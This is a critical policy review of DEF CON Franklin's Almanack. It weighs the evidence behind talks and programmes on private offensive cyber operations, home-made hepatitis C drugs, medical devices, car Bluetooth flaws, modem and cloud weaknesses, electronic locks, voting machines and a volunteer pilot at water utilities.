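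This is far from tolerating vigilantes, since only companies can join and a lone researcher like Stykas gets no protection. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, compare the plan to defence contracting. They explain that it relies on an exemption in the anti-hacking law for the lawful work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and that no court has decided whether the exemption covers private companies working for them. State and foreign laws still apply.

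The programme only partly addresses Franklin's worry about provoking a state. Its directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill someone or to count as an armed attack. It also excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or work wholly at its direction, according to The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad*. But officials are to assume that a gang has no such connection unless clear intelligence shows one, and a gang that a government merely protects remains a permitted target. Franklin believes that many of the worst gangs have such protection. The next day, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings about escalation and mistaken identity much like the Almanack's.

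*US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 15 October that the administration was still choosing staff for the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at large companies will accept such poorly defined risks. The FBI's own plans may matter sooner. It wants to disrupt gangs more often and warn victims faster, according to *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Stykas gave the four cryptocurrency companies this kind of fast warning.

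Progress on counting incidents has been slow. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, once CISA issues detailed rules. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for those rules and set a new target of May 2026. The rules would leave out most ordinary businesses, so they wouldn't produce the full count that Franklin wants.

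The DEF CON 33 edition returned to cybercrime in February 2026, six months before the memorandum. In the release, the University of Chicago Harris Cyber Policy Initiative describes hackers who exploit simple mistakes to infiltrate criminal networks in Russia, China and North Korea, and complains that governments have no way to "formally empower" them on a large scale. This is a better proposal than the first edition's, because formal empowerment implies that somebody checks who is doing the hacking. The Initiative also insists that the obstacle is a failure of imagination, not a legal problem. That has been hard to maintain since the memorandum, because the administration came up with a scheme quickly and most of the open questions about it are legal.

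### The $300 hepatitis C cure

Mixæl Swan Laufer speaks for the Four Thieves Vinegar Collective, an anarchist group that teaches people to make expensive medicines themselves. KQED described him in an earlier profile as a mathematics professor. At DEF CON 32 he presented a home laboratory, built from cheap computers and a reaction chamber, meant to let an amateur make the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir. Gilead sells the drug as Sovaldi for $1,000 a pill, or $84,000 for a twelve-week course. Franklin puts the cost of a homemade course at $300.

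The collective had already revised its figure. According to 404 Media's *‘Right to Repair for Your Body’* (2024), published in September, five months before the Almanack, Laufer said that the chemists had been wrong and that a course would cost just under $70. Both figures are presumably for materials, and neither would cover the testing that a manufacturer has to do. The $84,000 figure is also out of date, since it was the launch price in 2013. In 2019 Gilead began selling its own generic versions of two newer sofosbuvir combinations for $24,000, which is still a high price for someone without insurance.

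A bigger problem is that Franklin appears to present worldwide death figures as American ones. It introduces the talk as being about an epidemic "in the US" and then quotes Laufer's figures of a quarter of a million deaths a year and fifty million people infected. The talk's abstract, *Eradicating Hepatitis C With BioTerrorism* (DEF CON, 2024), gives the same totals without mentioning the United States. They match the World Health Organization's worldwide estimates of 50 million infections and 242,000 deaths in 2022. Roughly 13,000 people died of hepatitis C in the US that year.

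Laufer's arithmetic is correct, since 250,000 deaths a year is one every 2.1 minutes. He also says that the rate was one every three minutes five years earlier and concludes that the epidemic is getting worse faster, but the WHO's estimates fell from 399,000 deaths in 2015 to 290,000 in 2019 and 242,000 in 2022. Changes in method may explain some of the fall, but the estimates don't support his conclusion.

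Franklin also cites no statute, case or official to support the collective's slogan that "the feds" call saving a life this way bioterrorism. The federal ban on biological weapons covers germs and toxins meant for use as weapons, and an antiviral pill is neither. Selling unapproved drugs is illegal under other laws, and Laufer told 404 Media that he performs "federal felonies on stage". In an earlier interview, TFSR's *4 Thieves Vinegar Collective*, he described the group's method as often "intellectual property theft", which is much more accurate than "bioterrorism". The slogan is a problem because the policy takeaway also uses "bioterrorism" in its ordinary sense, as something regulators must prevent.

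### Access and safety

The best argument for home-made medicine is that some people will otherwise get none. Untreated hepatitis C can destroy the liver, so a patient who can't get the approved drug has to weigh a home-made pill with uncertain effects against the disease. A regulator who considers only the pill will overlook the harm of going untreated.

Still, the talk offers little reason to trust the pill. A chemical reaction can leave solvents, by-products or unreacted ingredients that look the same as the drug, and detecting them takes laboratory instruments and training. A batch may also contain too little of the drug, which a patient might not discover until a blood test showed that the virus was still there. Licensed factories make mistakes too. In 2018 regulators found a probable carcinogen in valsartan, a common blood-pressure medicine, from a large Chinese manufacturer. They used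 batch records to recall it, but nobody could trace pills made in hundreds of kitchens.

Even pure sofosbuvir wouldn't live up to Laufer's claim in his abstract that one pill a day for twelve weeks gets rid of the virus. Doctors prescribe the drug together with other antivirals. In a small trial that Edward Gane and colleagues published in 2013, sofosbuvir alone cured six of ten previously untreated patients with genotype 2 or 3, two of the virus's main strains. Sofosbuvir with ribavirin, an older antiviral, cured every previously untreated patient with those genotypes, but only one of ten patients with genotype 1 whom earlier treatment hadn't helped. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires its strongest warning on this class of drugs, because they can reactivate hepatitis B, sometimes fatally, in people who have carried it. Doctors test for hepatitis B before starting treatment,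 but someone following instructions at home might not know to.

Franklin's summary credits the collective with showing that hobbyists can build a complete drug-making process and "produce vital medicines", but the chapter mentions no independent test of a batch and no patient who has taken one. Scientific American's *An Anarchist Is Teaching Patients to Make Their Own Medications* noted that it was unclear whether anybody had ever used the EpiPencil, the group's home-made allergy injector, in an emergency, and that health professionals had warned strongly against the idea. To support Laufer's statement that "anybody can" make medicines this way, several people outside the collective would have to follow the instructions and have a laboratory test what they made.

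Franklin admits that home production may be unreliable and hard to trace, but still proposes that DEF CON and its villages teach health charities about do-it-yourself options for serving people in extreme poverty. This is the weakest recommendation in the chapter, because those charities have safer choices. Fortune (2018) reported that the non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases Initiative was working with an Egyptian manufacturer on a combination treatment that could cost $300 in Malaysia. The price of generic combinations has since fallen to as little as $60 a course in some poorer countries, less than Laufer's revised price for one drug. The WHO also estimates that only 36% of people with hepatitis C had been diagnosed by the end of 2022, and making medicines at home does not help diagnose the rest.

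Patients in rich countries have a stronger case for an alternative, and some have imported factory-made generics. James Freeman, an Australian doctor, helped people do this and reported in 2016 that about nine in ten were cured. He worked around the patent system much as Laufer wants to, but he also tracked the patients' results.

### Medical devices

The Biohacking Village, where Laufer's talk took place, also runs a laboratory in which manufacturers let hackers examine their products. At DEF CON 32, ten manufacturers brought 25 devices, presumably ones they were fairly confident in, and attendees made 42 findings in 20 hours. Franklin doesn't break the findings down by severity, so they could include anything from a cosmetic bug to a danger to patients, but they do show that the outside testing was worthwhile.

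A researcher who goes by v3ga made more alarming claims. He said that he had needed only two minutes at one closed medical system to run his own code on it, that the FDA had accepted devices after he reported critical flaws, and that a machine for cleaning hospital items could be made to overheat dangerously. If he is right, the agency's reviews have a serious gap. But Franklin names no device and gives no dates, which makes the claims hard to check. The dates matter because Congress tightened the rules in December 2022, and since March 2023 makers of new connected devices have had to show the FDA how they will find and fix flaws. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so his findings may concern devices cleared under the old rules and be weak evidence about the new ones.

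v3ga wants manufacturers to test devices as hospitals use them, connected to a network full of other equipment, instead of judging each flaw in isolation. Franklin's takeaway adds legal protection for researchers who report problems in good faith. Both are modest requests, and the laboratory's results support them better than any talk in the chapter supports home-made drugs.

Lacey Harbour looked further ahead in her talk, to hospitals that print implants on site. Software, which increasingly uses AI, turns a patient's scan into a three-dimensional model and helps design an implant that fits. A printer near the operating theatre then makes it. Harbour argues that regulators will have to treat the printer and the implant as one system, because tampering with the printer could ruin the implant. The FDA raised questions about responsibility and training in a 2021 discussion paper. Harbour asks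 whether hospital networks are secure enough for this. Her warning is a forecast, since Franklin's account describes no attack on such a system, but ransomware gangs have already broken into many hospitals, which is a reason to take it seriously.

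## Flaws in products and voting machines, and the volunteer pilot at water utilities

The Almanack's last chapter has firmer evidence than the talks about ransomware and home-made drugs. Most of its items describe product flaws, which other researchers can also look for, and one describes a field trial with volunteers at water utilities. The chapter is usually less convincing when Franklin uses a flaw to argue for a policy.

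### Bluetooth in cars

DEF CON Franklin reports that Vladyslav Zubkov and Martin Strohmeier found over sixty novel vulnerabilities in 22 cars. A year later, they published the work with colleagues at WOOT '25, a peer-reviewed conference on attack techniques. *Bluetooth Security Testing with BlueToolkit* (Zubkov, Sacchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 128 vulnerabilities.

Their tool ran up to 44 tests on each car. Seven only gather information, such as whether the car accepts new pairings at any time, and the other 37 check for specific attacks. The information tests produced 61 of the 128 positive results. Another 21 came from flaws in Bluetooth's design and 46 from manufacturers' mistakes in implementing it. The design flaws and implementation mistakes add up to 67, which is probably the source of Franklin's figure of "over sixty".

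The count is per car, so a weakness that affects five cars counts five times. Only four of the attacks were new, so "novel" is wrong for most of the findings. The number of cars that failed at least one attack test, 19 of 22, is more informative. However, two cars, a 2021 Renault Megane and a 2023 Toyota Corolla, account for 17 of the 46 implementation flaws, and Zubkov and colleagues don't claim that their sample is representative.

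One of the new attacks can take over a driver's online accounts. From within Bluetooth range, the attacker intercepts the connection between the driver's phone and the car. He finds the phone number, looks up which accounts use it and requests a password reset for one of them. He then reads the security code when the phone passes the text message to the car. This works only if the driver has let the car read messages and the service sends its codes by text, or by a phone call that he can intercept in the same way.

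In its takeaway, Franklin complains that patches are scarce and hard to install, testing methods are scattered, and cars that aren't connected have become hard to buy. It makes no recommendation in these complaints, and much of this closely follows the talk's abstract, reproduced in InfoconDB's *Exploiting Bluetooth* (2024).

A legal duty to supply security updates throughout a car's life would fit the evidence from Zubkov and colleagues better than a requirement to use a recent version of Bluetooth. Most of the attacks in their study were already public. Although a new version took about seven years on average to reach the cars they studied, they saw no clear sign that newer versions were safer. They had only a few cars for each version.

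### From one company's mistake to a case for regulation

Internet providers manage their customers' modems remotely through TR-069, a protocol from 2004. Franklin writes that Sam Curry, a security researcher, found weaknesses in TR-069 that could have let an attacker change the settings on millions of modems at Cox, a large American provider. It argues that no manufacturer will pay to replace the old code until providers demand it, and that no provider will update until all the modems in use are ready. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which nobody gains by acting alone even though everyone would gain if all acted. Franklin concludes that the government should step in.

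Curry's own account, *Hacking Millions of Modems (and Investigating Who Hacked My Modem)*, doesn't support the first step. He writes that he wasn't very interested in attacking TR-069 itself, partly because outsiders couldn't reach it. He looked instead at the website for Cox's business customers, which gave access to about 700 commands on the company's internal systems. The server normally refused his unauthorised requests, but it sometimes accepted one if he sent it several times. He could search for a customer by name, get the identifiers of that customer's equipment and send it new settings. To prove this, he renamed his own wireless network "Curry".

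Curry told Cox about the flaw on 4 March 2024. The company took down the exposed commands within six hours, and by the next day he could no longer reproduce the attack. Cox had made the mistake and could fix it without waiting for a manufacturer or a competitor, so this is nearly the opposite of a collective action problem. The flaw also doesn't explain the 2021 hack of Curry's modem that made him curious, because the faulty service didn't go live until 2023. Curry was among the speakers who reviewed the Almanack, so he also missed the Almanack's mistake.

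Franklin could still be right about TR-069. Suppose a safer protocol would cost a manufacturer and a provider $2 million each, and would be worth $5 million to each if both adopted it but nothing if only one did. Each would come out $3 million ahead if both adopted it, but would lose $2 million by adopting it alone. Neither wants to go first, but once one has committed, the other would profit by following.

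A problem like that may need little from the government. A standards body could set a common deadline, or a big buyer could force the change. Cox, which rents modems to its customers, could make a safer protocol a condition of its next large order.

The case for regulation is stronger if hijacked modems mostly harm customers, or strangers whom criminals attack through them, rather than the provider. The provider may then spend too little on security even if the manufacturer is ready. Legal liability or a minimum standard would address this. Franklin would need to show how many modems remain exposed and how much attacks on them have cost. A November 2016 attack would have been a better example. Malware sent commands to home routers through the network port that TR-069 uses, disrupting service for about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

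In the abstract of his talk, Curry worried instead that broadband equipment is becoming "scarily centralized". A rule based on his case would limit what a provider's support tools can do to every customer's modem at once.

### Cloud accounts and building passes

Bill Demirkapi's research gives Franklin a better argument for regulation. He searched very large datasets, including data from antivirus scanning services, and found more than 66,000 abandoned domains that attackers could take over and more than 15,000 exposed cloud credentials.

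The domain problem arises when a company points a web address, say shop.example.com, at a rented cloud server, then gives up the server but forgets to remove the pointer. Whoever gets that server's address next can run a website under the company's name. The credentials are secret keys that programs use to log in, and developers often copy them into code that other people can read.

These counts of actual exposures at thousands of companies are more informative to a legislator than a single successful attack. They also show a conflict of incentives, since cloud providers design the systems but their customers suffer the break-ins. According to Franklin, providers have known about the domain problem since 2015, and Amazon Web Services chooses not to revoke leaked credentials automatically, even after someone reports them.

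The takeaway recommends only "regulatory frameworks" that give providers better incentives. The research suggests a more specific rule, such as requiring providers to disable a leaked credential within a fixed time of a credible report. Providers could reasonably object that this might shut down a customer's working service without warning, so the rule would need a short notice period.

Babak Javadi, Aaron Levy and Nick Draffen examined iCLASS SE, a widely used system of electronic building passes from HID Global that depends on secret cryptographic keys. Over seven years, they found defects that they combined into an attack, which recovered some of those keys from the secure chips meant to protect them.

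Franklin notes in its takeaway that the attack does less damage where a customer has its own keys, so a government office could ask its supplier whether its passes use unique keys.

In their talk on electric vehicle charging networks, Harry Krejsa and Sarah Hipel named five technologies for hackers to probe, but Franklin's account mentions no specific flaws.

### Electronic lockers and Digilock's letter

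Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke tested electronic locks from two manufacturers, Digilock and Schulte-Schlagbaum. They found fairly cheap ways to copy keys and to use access to one lock to open the others. They also warned people not to choose a PIN they use elsewhere, because a thief who reads the code from a gym locker may also have the code for the phone inside.

Franklin's takeaway repeats word for word a sentence from the item on cars, about "big tech companies" that add connectivity and disclaim responsibility. The sentence fits badly here, because this item describes physical attacks on products from specialist lock makers. Franklin adds that a company whose lock is this insecure "could be negligent". That may be right, but Franklin doesn't propose any change to the law. The researchers' advice about PINs is more immediately useful.

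Giese and Luedtke had contacted Digilock months before the conference, but the company sent a cease-and-desist demand the day before their talk. After the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, provided legal help, Digilock withdrew the demand and the talk went ahead. Shostack calls the company's conduct irresponsible but doesn't say why it objected so late.

The researchers had followed the usual rules of coordinated disclosure but still received a legal threat. Such a threat can work even if the company would lose in court, because a speaker with one evening to decide has to consider the cost of a lawsuit. Giese and Luedtke had expert help at short notice. A student speaking at a small conference without that help might cancel, and the Almanack would not have included a cancelled talk.

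One letter can't show how often this happens, but it is a good argument for protecting researchers who report flaws in good faith. Franklin requests that protection for medical devices but not in its takeaway on locks.

### The Voting Village

Anyone attending DEF CON can take part in the Voting Village's workshop on voting machines, the electronic pollbooks that check voters in, and remote voting systems. In 2024 a vendor brought a proposed system for voting by mobile phone. Participants found vulnerabilities in it that Blaze and Terranova, in their summary for the Almanack, call "critical and fundamental". Blaze and Terranova also praise the vendor for cooperating.

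Participants also found new flaws in several widely used ballot-marking devices and direct-recording electronic (DRE) machines. A ballot-marking device prints a paper ballot after the voter makes choices on a screen. A DRE machine stores the vote in its memory, and some models keep no paper record. Blaze and Terranova don't name the machines or describe the flaws, so an election official can't tell from the Almanack whether a particular county uses an affected machine.

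Officials have long disputed what the workshop proves. In 2018 the National Association of Secretaries of State, which represents the chief election officials of most states, objected that participants had unlimited physical access to machines, most of them no longer in use, and faced none of the safeguards around a real election. This is a fair reply to the claim that hackers could easily change a result. It is less convincing for machines still in wide use, and locks and seals do little against a dishonest insider or an accidental software error.

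Blaze and Terranova recommend using only "software independent" voting systems. Ronald Rivest and John Wack introduced the term in 2006 for a system in which an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A paperless DRE machine doesn't qualify, because the software makes the only record of the vote, leaving nothing to check it against.

Paper ballots help only if someone checks them. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and compare them with the announced result until they have strong enough evidence that it is right or have counted every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5%, if the announced outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 5% chance of letting it stand.

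The number of ballots to check depends mainly on how close the election was. In a two-candidate race, one common method needs on average about 2 ln(1/r)/m² ballots, where r is the risk limit and m is the winning margin. Confirming a ten-point win takes around 600 ballots, even in a very large state, but confirming a one-point win takes around 60,000.

If a ballot-marking device prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, an audit also can't detect the error. When Matthew Bernhard and colleagues rigged such machines for an experiment published in 2020, fewer than 7% of participants who received no prompting told a poll worker about the error. This is a good reason to have most people mark their ballots by hand and keep the devices for voters who need them.

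This is the most usable recommendation in the chapter. A state legislature could write it into law, and it would make sense even if nobody ever attacked a voting machine, because ordinary software errors happen too. However, it would disadvantage overseas voters and some disabled voters, who would benefit most from voting by phone.

### Volunteers at water utilities

The Almanack came out about three months after the water pilot began, too early for results. Franklin reported that it had connected some of its 331 volunteers with six water systems in Oregon, Indiana, Vermont and Utah. The entry presents a free and scalable task force as a hope, but the executive summary describes volunteers as already providing "free, scalable hands-on support".

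According to Cybersecurity Dive, Franklin had sent only 27 of its nearly 450 volunteers to utilities by August 2026. They had helped 21 utilities in seven states, and Franklin was still working with six. Cybersecurity Dive's account differs slightly from other records in that it counts seven utilities in the original pilot and describes work in Idaho, which is not among the seven states listed in SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026).

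The volunteers mostly helped staff with simple tasks, such as replacing default passwords, requiring a second step at login and working out which devices were on their networks. They also helped write attack response plans, which almost none of the utilities had. Most visits were meant to be short, with the volunteer available by phone afterwards, so the drop from 21 utilities to six is not in itself a failure.

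The utilities were grateful, and Chelsie Johnson, who runs public works in Wilder, Idaho, has passed on what she learned to neighbouring towns. But gratitude and the number of visits don't show whether a utility became harder to attack. Finding out would require testing its defences before and after the volunteers' help, preferably alongside similar utilities that got no help.

The usual total of 150,000 water and wastewater systems overstates the task, because about 100,000 of them serve places like schools and factories, according to The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center*. About 50,000 are community systems, and 91% of those, or about 45,500, serve fewer than 10,000 people. If Franklin placed all 450 volunteers at the rate it managed with the first 27 during the trial, they would reach about 350 utilities, fewer than 1% of these small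 systems.

The pilot's main difficulty was that utilities lacked the time to use its volunteers. Braun told Cybersecurity Dive that volunteers were "beating down our doors" for more assignments, but some utilities dropped out to deal with lead pipes or chemical pollution. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one utility Franklin's staff met had two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade.

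Franklin also examined security companies' free offers to water utilities and found most useless, because a utility first had to buy an expensive device or hire a consultant to interpret the data. This may be the pilot's most valuable result, since it suggests that policymakers shouldn't blame small utilities for turning down free help or count such offers as protection.

On 7 August 2026, Franklin and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA) launched the Water Watch Center, which pays companies to monitor small utilities' networks. Intruders had hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July, and about a dozen states reported similar activity. Officials suspected Iran but had not confirmed its involvement. The launch announcement, *Water Watch Center Launches to Defend Rural Utilities From Cyberattacks* (Municipal Sewer & Water, 2026), acknowledges that the volunteer work had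 exposed an "intractable problem" of scale.

Five companies provide the monitoring. When a company's software detects something suspicious, the company alerts the utility, which can fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer. Volunteers also connect utilities to the service, which Braun says is one of the most expensive steps. These tasks suit volunteers better than monitoring does, since nobody can expect unpaid people to watch a network day and night.

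Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group told SiliconANGLE that monitoring tools designed for office networks may miss someone tampering directly with the controllers that run a plant's equipment. Even when a tool raises an alert, someone at the utility still has to respond to it.

By late November the center was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). More than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is about five times as many as the volunteers had helped by August, but the systems that contacted the center don't necessarily have monitored networks.

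Grants pay for this work, and the first money came from Craig Newmark. Braun wants to add tens of thousands of utilities and told Cybersecurity Dive that the federal government will eventually have to pay. He suggests that Congress increase the funding it already provides for rural water systems through a contract with the NRWA.

A legal requirement would reach utilities that never ask for help, which money alone wouldn't do. But groups like the NRWA have fought federal cybersecurity rules, arguing that utilities would have to raise their prices. The Record reports that New York and several other states have responded by combining rules with grants. If Congress paid for the monitoring, the NRWA would have a much weaker reason to oppose making it compulsory.
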